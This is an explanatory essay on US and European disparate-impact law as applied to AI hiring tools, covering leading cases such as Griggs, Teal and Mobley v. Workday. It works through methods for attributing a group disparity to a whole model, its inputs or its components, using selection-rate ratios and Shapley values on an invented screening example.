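# Attributing a harmful aggregate outcome to a specific component of a learned model

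## What it means to name the practice behind a disparity

Attributing a harmful aggregate outcome to a component of a learned model means finding the part of a decision-making system that leaves one group worse off than another. The outcome is aggregate because it appears only across many decisions. The problem can arise wherever software sorts people, but US employment law gives it an unusually definite form. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute against discrimination at work, lets workers challenge a hiring rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group more than another, even if the employer meant no harm. To win such a case, known as a disparate-impact claim, workers must identify a "particular employment practice" and prove that it caused the inequality, because unequal results alone are not enough.

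It is easy to name the practice behind a disparity when it is a diploma requirement or a written test, but it is unclear what to name when a neural network reads a CV and returns a yes or a no. People have given several incompatible answers.

### Measuring the disparity

A disparity is a difference between groups in the rate of a favourable outcome, such as passing a screen or getting a job. If 60% of group A and 90% of group B pass a screen, the difference is 30 percentage points and the ratio is 60/90, or 0.67.

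The difference and the ratio between two selection rates can give very different impressions, so a claim about the size of a disparity means little unless it names the measure. A procedure that selects 1% of one group and 2% of the other has a difference of one point and a ratio of 0.5. A procedure that selects 98% and 99% has the same one-point difference but a ratio of 0.99, which looks negligible, even though it rejects the first group twice as often (2% versus 1%).

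US practice relies on the ratio of selection rates because of a rule of thumb in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal bodies adopted jointly. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces Title VII against employers. Under the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio of 0.67 is below that threshold. However, the rule doesn't account for the number of people involved, and courts have never treated it as decisive. Some courts have used significance tests, which measure how far a gap lies from what chance would produce, and most have judged the numbers case by case.

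The Guidelines apparently remain in force at the EEOC, though probably not for long. Other agencies have already dropped them. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the copy that applied to federal contractors, effective 26 October 2026, but did not affect other agencies' use of the text. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets the rules for federal hiring, announced that it had also removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the Guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December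 2026.

Rates and ratios can still be calculated without the Guidelines, but the necessary records may no longer be kept. A separate EEOC proposal would end the duty to keep data that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without such data, a claimant would struggle to show a disparity, let alone trace it to a practice.

### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

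Disparate-impact liability began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still violated Title VII, which also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Nobody had to search for the practice behind the disparity, because Duke Power had put its requirements in writing.

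*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) dealt with a harder case, in which one step of a promotion process disadvantaged Black candidates but the whole process did not. A state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor posts to pass a written examination first. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54.17%). That was about 68% of the pass rate for the 259 white candidates, which was therefore roughly 80%. The agency then chose among those who had passed, considering past work, supervisors' recommendations and seniority. It also applied what the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme, though the state disputed that description. It promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%).

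| Measure | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the examination | 54.17% | about 80% | 0.68 |
| Promoted in the end | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The state argued that its final figures, the "bottom line", answered the complaint. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's chance to compete, so the agency could not make up for the harm to candidates who had failed the examination by later favouring others of their race. Justice Powell objected in dissent, with some force, that the claimants had proved their case with group figures and could not then stop the employer from replying with the same kind of figures.

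*Teal* established that a component can have its own disparity, even one in the opposite direction from that of the whole process. But the Court could identify the examination's disparity only because the examination was a separate pass-fail step that every candidate took, so its pass rates could be calculated. The case also shows that the four-fifths rule is sensitive to small changes in the numbers when groups are small. Five more passes among the 48 Black candidates would have raised the examination's ratio above 0.8.

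Many employers have no fixed requirement such as a diploma or test. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Fort Worth, applied for four promotions, and each went to a white candidate. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria, so white supervisors used their own judgment. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that claimants could bring disparate-impact claims against such subjective methods too. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, Duke Power could have avoided liability in *Griggs* by adding a short interview to its diploma and test requirements.

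Four of the justices who had widened the doctrine also wanted to limit it. Justice O'Connor wrote for the four that the claimant was responsible for "isolating and identifying" the specific practice behind the statistics. The claimant then had to show, with statistical evidence, that this practice had excluded people because of their membership in a protected group. O'Connor conceded that identifying the practice might be harder with subjective criteria than with standardized tests. Because only a plurality joined that part of the opinion, it did not yet bind lower courts.

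In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court adopted the position a plurality had taken a year earlier in *Watson*, that a claimant had to show that a specific practice had created the disparity. The case concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other workers were white. An appeals court had let the claim proceed on that contrast alone, and the Supreme Court reversed. Its reason was partly fairness, since a workforce can be unbalanced for innocent reasons. The Court also feared that employers who faced suits over raw statistics would protect themselves by hiring to quotas.

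*Wards Cove* went further and left the claimant with the burden of persuasion on whether the practice had a business justification. Congress reversed that part in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which set out the three stages through which a claim now passes:

1. The claimant shows that the employer uses a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
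3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, which the employer refuses to adopt.

At stage two, the employer must defend whatever practice the claimant named at stage one, whether that is a whole hiring system or one question on the application form. The alternative at stage three must be an alternative to that same practice.

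Title VII ordinarily requires the claimant to prove causation for each challenged practice, but Congress wrote an exception in section 703(k)(1)(B)(i), the inseparability clause. If the claimant can demonstrate that the elements of the decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the process "may be analyzed as one employment practice". The claimant has to prove that separation is impossible, and saying that it would be difficult is not enough.

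The last of the leading cases, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), arose under a different statute, the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Act but attached safeguards, including a "robust causality requirement" meant to protect defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". The Court did not say how to measure whether a defendant had created a disparity or merely passed it along.

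### The dispute since 2025

The federal government has since turned against the doctrine. President Trump's executive order 14281 of 23 April 2025, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability in every context as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department accordingly removed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funds (McGuireWoods, *DOJ Promulgates Final Rule Removing Disparate Impact Regulations Under Title VI*, 2025). Those regulations belonged to Title VI, a separate part of the 1964 Act. The main document on employment is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion of 9 June from the department's legal advisers.

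The opinion's central claim is that disparate impact should serve only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. This claim shapes its reading of each of the three stages. The employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An alternative must be equally effective, including on cost. On causation, the claimant must show that the challenged practice itself produced the disparity, not outside factors or the employer's other practices, and must already allege facts supporting this when filing suit.

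One argument for this reading is that nearly every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears liability for a disparity alone has a reason to avoid it by deciding by race. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion examination because white candidates had done better. There is also a good practical argument in a footnote: until someone identifies the practice, the employer does not know what it has to justify.

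Opponents reply that the law never punished disparities alone. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* points out that claimants already have to connect the disparity to a policy, and that employers already escape liability if they can justify the policy. It also argues that the opinion contradicts the 1991 Act and relies on a 2026 voting-rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, that has no bearing on employment. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* reports an objection from Stacey Young, a former senior attorney in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, that discriminatory outcomes do not always come from explicit animus.

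The critics have the stronger argument on intent, because *Griggs* itself imposed liability after a finding of no intent, and Congress later wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute. The two sides disagree less about causation than their tone suggests, since both accept that a claimant must tie the disparity to a practice. The opinion's version of that requirement still has two difficulties.

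A neutral rule produces a disparity only when the groups already differ in whatever the rule measures, so the disparity always has a source outside the employer as well as one inside. In *Griggs*, Black workers at Duke Power had grown up with segregated and inferior schools, and the diploma requirement turned that disadvantage into lost jobs. If an outside source were enough to defeat causation, Duke Power would have won. The causation requirement makes sense only if it means showing what the practice added.

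The other difficulty is that the Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not discuss the inseparability clause, Congress's exception to the specific-causation requirement of *Wards Cove*. The opinion describes the 1991 Act as leaving that requirement in place, which is accurate as a statement of the default rule, but the exception may matter more for software whose parts are hard to separate.

None of this has stopped private litigation. The opinion guides executive agencies but does not bind courts, and the National Law Review notes that private claimants and state agencies can still enforce the statute. The EEOC has continued its own retreat, and in October 2026 it withdrew its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) reports that lawyers still advise employers to monitor selection outcomes, partly because some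 jurisdictions now expressly prohibit AI hiring tools that have an unjustified disparate impact. Claimants are already suing over such tools, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, a case against a vendor of applicant-screening software.

### When the decision comes from a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. To build one that chooses job applicants, developers supply a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and past cases, such as old applications and the decisions that followed. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to the recorded decisions. If earlier recruiters favoured one group, a model that imitates them well will probably favour it too.

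Some learned systems still have visible stages. One program might extract years of experience from a CV, a second turn the extracted facts into a score, and a third compare the score with a cut-off that a manager chose. A claimant could examine each stage much as the claimants in *Teal* examined the written test. End-to-end training removes these divisions. The system takes in the text of the CV and produces a decision, and training adjusts every step in between at the same time, with the final decision as the only target. The intermediate steps are long lists of numbers that nobody chose or labelled, and none of them has a pass rate.

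So the claimant needs some other way to connect a component with the disparity. A component is any part of a learned system that someone might name as the cause, from a field on the application form to a decision about training data. Two kinds of technique are available. Attribution assigns each component a share of the outcome. Intervention changes one component, holds the others fixed and records how the outcome changes. At Duke Power, an intervention would have meant dropping the diploma requirement, keeping the intelligence test and counting who then got the jobs.

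Dividing a disparity among a model's components does not necessarily show how the disparity would change if one component were removed. Similarly, an accountant can split the rent on a shared office between two departments in several defensible ways, but none of the splits shows what the rent would be if one department moved out. Title VII uses the word "causes", which sounds closer to the effect of removing a component, but the statute does not specify a method.

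### A running example

We can compare the answers using a simple invented example. A firm screens applicants on whether their CV has a career gap, meaning a long stretch without a job, and whether a current employee has referred them. It rejects only those with a gap and no referral.

In group A, 50% of applicants have a gap and 80% have no referral. In group B, the figures are 25% and 40%. The two traits are independent within each group, so the share of applicants with both is the product of the two percentages, which is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in group A and 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 in group B.

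| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 50% | 25% |
| No referral | 80% | 40% |
| Both, and so rejected | 40% | 10% |
| Pass | 60% | 90% |

The ratio of pass rates is 0.67, well under four-fifths. If a recruiter had written this screen into a handbook, a claimant could quote the sentence and move on to stage two. Now suppose that a network trained end to end on the firm's past decisions treats every applicant in exactly the same way. The rejections and the disparity are identical, but there is no sentence to quote. A claimant asked to name the specific practice might offer any of the following:

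- the whole model, since the employer adopted it as a unit and it returns a single decision;
- an input, such as the career-gap entry or the referral entry;
- a causal path, meaning a route by which group membership comes to affect the decision, for instance through the social networks that supply referrals;
- an internal mechanism, some set of units inside the network that responds when a gap and a missing referral occur together;
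- a choice that the developers made in training, such as which past decisions to use as examples;
- a comparison with another model that would serve the firm about as well with a smaller disparity, which might make it unnecessary to name any part;
- nothing specific, because the parts produce the result only in combination, in which case the claimant has to rely on the inseparability clause.

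## The view that the whole model is the practice

The simplest approach is to name the whole model as the challenged practice. An employer adopts a screening model as a unit, runs every applicant through it and acts on the result, so a claimant can count how many people in each group passed without examining the model's internals. Courts have long treated employment tests this way. Duke Power's intelligence test had many questions, and the plaintiffs in *Griggs* did not need to show which ones had disadvantaged Black applicants.

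### Why a model may be easier to challenge than a manager

In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the American law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that opaque models make discrimination easier to prove, though many legal scholars think they make it harder. They say algorithms have three properties that human decision-makers lack: consistency, replicability and flatness.

A consistent process applies the same criteria, with the same weights, to everyone. A manager may judge two identical CVs differently depending on mood, fatigue or the order in which they arrive, and this noise makes it hard to show that a pattern of rejections came from one practice. Language models also produce their answers partly at random, so the same CV can get two different scores. The professors reply that the answers still come from a fixed distribution, which keeps the rates stable over a large population.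 That is right as long as the model stays fixed. If a vendor retrains its software every few months, each retraining produces a new model, and last year's figures may not describe this year's model.

Replicability means that someone can run the model again, on the same applications or on altered ones, and compare the results, which cannot be done with past interviews.

A manager's decision mixes explicit criteria, unconscious bias, office culture and emotion, any of which could exclude people independently. A model has one set of inputs, one set of weights and one output. It is flat in the sense that it has no competing motives to disentangle, even if it has billions of parameters. On this account, "human cognition is the original black box", and disparate-impact law developed to police decisions whose workings nobody could inspect.

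Flatness seems the weakest part of the argument. Title VII concerns practices and their effects, and a network without motives can still have several internal routes to the same disparity. But the argument doesn't depend on flatness, because counting passes and rejections requires no assumptions about what happens inside the network.

Kim and Eisler contrast the algorithm with the managers in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million current and former female employees wanted to sue together over pay and promotion, which Wal-Mart had largely left to the discretion of local managers. The Supreme Court refused to let them proceed as a class because they had not identified a common way in which thousands of managers used that discretion. A model, however, is a central process that applies the same criteria to every case. The contrast is fair, but as Kim and Eisler note in a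 footnote, *Dukes* was about whether the women's claims had enough in common for a single class action. It left intact the rule from *Watson* that claimants can challenge subjective discretion as a practice.

### Measuring a disparity from outputs alone

In the running example, the outputs-only method is easy to carry out. It consists of putting 1,000 applicants from each group through the firm's network and counting the passes. Nobody needs to know about the career gaps and referrals to get the ratio of 0.67.

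Jiafu An, Difang Huang, Chen Lin and colleagues (2025) also worked from outputs alone in a large audit, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They had five language models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now several generations old. They assigned each candidate's race and gender at random, so the groups had similar experience, education and skills. The models tended to give women higher scores, and Black men lower scores, than white men with comparable qualifications. At a given cut-off, the gaps could shift a candidate's chance of getting the job by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

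The legal significance of a three-point gap depends on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 47% and 50% give a ratio of 0.94, while rates of 7% and 10% give 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The choice of groups also matters, because comparing all Black candidates with all white candidates would partly hide the penalty for Black men by averaging in Black women's higher scores.

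An and colleagues found all this without examining any internal units, but they measured something narrower than the disparity in a case like *Griggs*. Because they randomised identity, they isolated the direct effect, which is the change in a decision when only the signal of group membership changes. The same design would detect no problem at the firm in the running example. The firm's network ignores names, so swapping a name never alters a decision, yet it rejects group A four times as often as group B.

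To find that disparity, an auditor needs real applicants, or invented ones whose career gaps and referrals follow the real pattern in each group. The same requirement limits Kim and Eisler's proposal to let testers send synthetic profiles to hiring systems and sue over the results. Such profiles could expose a model that reacts to names, but they would reveal a disparate impact only if the testers already knew how the relevant traits differ between groups.

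### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading American case on the question, the plaintiff has not yet had to prove his claims. Workday sells hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onwards and got none of them. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it.

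In July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue and dismissed those of intentional discrimination. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. The specific practice at issue was the use of algorithmic decision-making tools to screen applicants. Workday objected that the tools varied from employer to employer. Lin accepted this but found it plausible that they shared a "common component" that discriminated. She relied on the number of rejections across many industries and employers, and on their timing. One arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied.

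A "common component" is a claim about the inside of the software, which nobody had yet examined. Lin inferred it because all the rejections involved Workday, though they all involved Mobley's CV too. But a judge at this stage takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether the claim is plausible, so the inference was enough to let the case proceed without establishing anything about the tools.

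The next major ruling concerned the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, under which people with similar claims can opt in to a joint case called a collective action. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 16 May 2025), Lin found that Mobley had "substantially alleged" a "unified policy" of letting Workday's AI assess applicants and recommend some over others. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports a match such as "strong" or "low". Workday argued that customers could switch its AI features off and that the effects might differ between employers. Lin replied that the collective included only people whom the AI had assessed, and that a policy can have a net disparate impact even if some units show none. She also cited *Dukes* itself,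 which had accepted that everyone harmed by one biased test could sue together.

Screening would not count as Workday's policy if the software merely applied criteria that an employer had chosen. The software would then be no different from a spreadsheet, and the affected applicants would fall outside the collective. So the boundary of the practice depends partly on who set the criteria, which a table of outputs won't always show.

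Kim and Eisler cite this ruling as support for treating an algorithm as a particular employment practice, but it is weaker support than it sounds. Lin described the standard as "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called it a "low bar". The ruling's only consequence was that potential members would receive notice of the case. The age claimants also apparently cannot rely on Title VII's inseparability clause. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the older and stricter reading from *Wards Cove* still governs age claims, because Congress had not changed the age statute in 1991 as it had changed Title VII.

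In July 2025 the alleged policy expanded to include HiredScore's tools. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reported that Lin had let applicants screened by those tools stay in the collective for the time being. HiredScore had been a separate business until Workday bought it in 2024, after the lawsuit began.

According to HR Dive (2026), Lin held on 6 March 2026 that the age statute's disparate-impact protection covers job applicants as well as employees. She dismissed some claims under California law and the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who had offered no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. Lin let the claimants file a new complaint, in which they alleged that the tools used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery, all of which can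 correlate with illness.

Lin let both sets of claims proceed on 22 June. The disability allegations fell within the permission she had given to amend, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also accepted that California law could apply because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its headquarters there. A new claim about Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add it. Workday says that its software looks only at job qualifications, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

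The disability claim is a difficulty for the view that identifying the whole model is enough. Because the claimant had no group statistics, she had to suggest which information in a CV might be causing the harm. Kim and Eisler would attribute this to a lack of information, not a defect in the law. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm assessed them, and those who do can see only their own result.

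The dispute over evidence in *Mobley* supports them. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it for legal advice. Beeler also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some of the customers had told the claimants to ask Workday. Workday has said publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but the claimants cannot check the results.

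In July, a judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal the age question, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). By September, the claimants were asking to proceed as a class, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

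Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three features, not one system. Besides Candidate Skills Match, these are Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age collective. It adds that the claimants' expert had no age data to analyse and declined to give an opinion on causation.

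One of Workday's points rests on a comparison that resembles a rough intervention. The claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Equal rejection rates by age with and without the feature would be good evidence against causation, but little can be inferred about rates from a list of these outcomes, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that a Workday tool produces a disparity.

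### Unexplained disparities in European law

European courts have been more explicit that a claimant may leave a disparity unexplained. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the British interior ministry required staff who wanted certain promotions to pass a generic test. A report found that candidates from Black and other ethnic minorities passed at 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and that candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody knew why the rates differed. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to explain the reason, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale reasoned that the Equality Act 2010 requires claimants to show a causal link between the rule and the disadvantage, which they commonly do with statistics, but does not require them to explain how the link works.

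The employer can still defend itself by showing that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing, or by justifying the test. Hale also observed that the rule and the underlying reason for a group's difficulty are both causes, since removing either would solve the problem. This account of causation is better than one that excuses the employer because the difficulty has an outside source, as some readings of the "robust causality" requirement risk doing.

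Removing a whole model is harder than dropping a test, because something has to replace it if there are many applicants and few jobs. If the firm in the running example chose the same number of people by lot, the expected ratio between the groups' selection rates would be 1. If it went back to the recruiters whose past decisions had trained the network, the ratio might stay at 0.67. A simple comparison of selection rates implicitly uses the lottery as its baseline. That baseline is reasonable for measuring what a screen does, but it doesn't predict what would happen if a court banned the screen.

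*Danfoss* (1989), a European Court of Justice decision on equal pay, is probably the closest precedent for a system whose workings outsiders cannot see. The Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements. In a sample of 157 workers, men earned 6.85% more than women on average, but the women could not see how the supplements contributed to anyone's pay. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women's average pay is lower across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its system does not discriminate.

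*Danfoss* places the burden created by an opaque system on the employer, who could make it transparent. Title VII has no equivalent presumption, and an American claimant still has to prove at stage one that the named practice caused the disparity. *Essop* transfers more easily, since *Griggs* and *Teal* did not require claimants to explain why a practice caused a disparity either. But each European case concerned a single employer, and the Home Office in *Essop* used a single test, which is rarely the situation with commercial hiring software.

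### Chains of tools, different versions and the later stages

Several tools may act in a chain, with one program reading CVs, another screening them and a third scoring those that remain. The overall pass rate is the product of the pass rates at each step, and so the ratios between groups also multiply. Two steps with ratios of 0.85 give 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72, so the whole chain falls below four-fifths although neither step does. This is a good reason to challenge the chain as a whole. But the total can also hide a disparity, since a step with a ratio of 0.7 followed by one of 1.4 gives 0.98. Under *Teal* the claimant could challenge the harmful step alone, but would first have to find out that it exists.

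Differences between employers cause a subtler problem. Suppose two employers use differently configured versions of a tool, and each version passes groups A and B at the same rate. One version is lenient and the other is strict, and most of group A applies to the employer using the strict version.

| | Lenient employer | Strict employer | Combined pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 of 250 pass (80%) | 150 of 750 pass (20%) | 35% |
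| Group B | 600 of 750 pass (80%) | 50 of 250 pass (20%) | 65% |

The combined ratio is 0.54, although neither version produced any of the disparity. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Pooling can also hide a real disparity at one employer among neutral results from many others.

In the District Court's May 2025 order, Lin replied that uneven effects do not defeat a claim about a unified policy. That is sound if the policy is unified and someone has calculated its net effect properly. To do so, an analyst would compare applicants for the same job and then combine those comparisons, which removes the paradox in the table. If older applicants did worse within most jobs at most employers, a shared cause in the software would become much more likely. The *Mobley* claimants need that evidence, and producing it requires applicant data that Workday's customers hold.

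A finding against the whole model gives an employer little guidance on what to change. Kim and Eisler answer that alternatives are easy to propose and test, such as removing a feature that correlates with race, retraining on more representative data or substituting a simpler model. Their first two suggestions alter a component, so someone still has to examine the parts. Still, a claimant could offer a complete replacement with a smaller disparity and leave the engineering to others. Kim and Eisler also concede that redesigning a model with race in mind may itself conflict with constitutional limits on racial classification.

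The remaining objection, from the Office of Legal Counsel's footnote, is that an employer must know what it has to justify. When the practice is the whole model, the employer knows it has to show that the model's decisions are job related. Employers have long defended written tests by checking whether scores predict performance at work, without explaining why each question helps. A company could likewise show a strong correlation between its network's outputs and job performance without understanding anything about the network, which undercuts Kim and Eisler's claim that opacity makes an employer's defence harder.

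Under Title VII, a practice must be job related for the position in question. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, according to its filings, and they hire for very different work. A tool that predicts performance well for accountants may not predict it at all for warehouse staff. Even if a court treats the tool as one practice when it measures the disparity, the defendant will have to show that the tool is job related for each job.

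## The view that an input to the model is the practice

Naming an input gives the employer something narrower to justify than a whole model. An input is any piece of information the model receives about an applicant, such as years of experience, a postcode or a career gap. It resembles a traditional hiring criterion because it is a fact about the applicant that the employer chose to consider. Duke Power considered whether applicants had finished high school, so it knew which criterion it had to defend. If a claimant names the career-gap input, the firm in the running example must similarly show that gaps bear on the job. The disability claim in *Mobley* comes close to this approach with its allegation about employment gaps.

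An input only partly resembles a diploma requirement, because the requirement also specifies what happens to applicants without a diploma. A model may weight a career gap heavily, lightly or only in combination with something else. So the claimant also has to show how much of the disparity comes from that input.

### Dividing a gap in scores

This is easiest when the model is a weighted sum. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way of splitting the difference between two rates in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately applied a similar idea to wage gaps in 1973. Suppose an employer multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gap between two groups' average scores then has one term for each input:

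gap in average score = Σ weight × (average input in group B − average input in group A)

An input contributes nothing if its weight is zero or if the groups have the same average.

Wage studies usually fit separate weights for each group, because employers may reward the same experience differently in men and women. The difference in weights adds a second component to the gap, which economists call "unexplained" and often treat as a possible sign of discrimination. An employer that applies one formula to everyone has no such component, so its entire gap is "explained". That is not a defence to a disparate-impact claim, because a diploma requirement can explain a disparity and still be unlawful.

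The firm's screen can also be written as a score. Each applicant gets one penalty point for a career gap and one for having no referral, and the firm rejects anyone with two. Group A averages 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 points, and group B averages 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65. Career gaps contribute 0.25 of the 0.65-point difference, and missing referrals contribute 0.4, or about 62% of it.

However, the firm decides whom to reject by comparing each applicant's own score, not their group's average, with a cut-off. As a result, a career gap makes no difference to an applicant with a referral but is decisive for one without. Although the linear method divides the gap in scores exactly, it therefore doesn't divide the gap in rejections.

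### Shapley values

Shapley values can handle inputs that interact. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide a team's earnings when each member's usefulness depends on who else is present. Imagine the members arriving one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the earnings rise when a particular member arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise. For member i of a team of n, it is

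φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of members that excludes i. |S| is the number of members in S, and v(S) is what they would earn without the others. The fraction is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

In machine learning, the inputs take the place of the team members. SHAP, the best-known version, usually explains a single prediction. An analyst fixes the inputs in S at one applicant's values, fills in the rest from other people's data and averages the model's outputs to get v(S). The result might show that a career gap lowered one person's score, but it doesn't explain a difference between groups.

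Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, adapted the method to divide the disparity itself. Their v(S) is the difference between the groups' rates when the model receives each person's real values for the inputs in S and random values for the rest. This difference is zero when S is empty and equals the full disparity when S contains every input, so the shares must add up to the disparity. Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, describe a simpler way to calculate the same shares, which is to average each input's ordinary Shapley values within each group and subtract one average from the other.

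Begley and colleagues tried this on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Marital status contributed more to the model's accuracy than any other input, and it also contributed heavily to the gender disparity. An employer may therefore most want to keep the input that a claimant most wants to remove. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) used Shapley values to define and explain unfairness in the same data, and traced the gender disparity to age, working hours and marital status.

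### Dividing the running example

The firm rejects 40% of group A and 10% of group B. One way to divide the 30-point difference is to keep the screen fixed and give group A the characteristics of group B one at a time. If group A had group B's rate of career gaps, 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of it would be rejected, which removes 20 points. Then equalising referrals removes the other 10. In the opposite order, referrals remove 20 points and career gaps remove 10. The order matters because each trait leads to rejection only in people who also have the other. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each input 15 points, and Begley and colleagues' version gives the same answer here.

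The alternative is to change the screen and keep the applicants the same. If the firm deleted the gap condition, it would reject everyone without a referral, which is 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and the disparity would rise to 40 points. If it deleted the referral condition, it would reject everyone with a gap, which is 50% of group A and 25% of group B, and the disparity would fall to 25 points.

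| Percentage points | Career gap | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity removed by equalising this input first | 20 | 20 |
| Disparity removed by equalising this input second | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley share | 15 | 15 |
| Disparity after deleting this condition from the screen | 40 | 25 |

The figures in the first two rows show what would happen if the groups resembled each other more. They might help a government decide whether to spend on childcare or on job networks. The Shapley share splits 30 points without favouring either order. Only the last row describes changes that the firm could make itself, which a court would need to know before ordering it to drop a condition.

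The two conditions have equal Shapley shares, but dropping each one has a different effect. Dropping the gap condition makes the disparity worse. Dropping the referral condition reduces the difference in pass rates by 5 points, but the rates become 50% and 75%, so their ratio stays at 0.67.

Deleting an input from a trained network is also ambiguous, because the network still expects a value. Entering "gap" for everyone produces the 40-point disparity. Entering "no gap" for everyone lets every applicant through, so the disparity disappears. Entering a value drawn at random from all applicants leaves a 15-point disparity if the groups are the same size.

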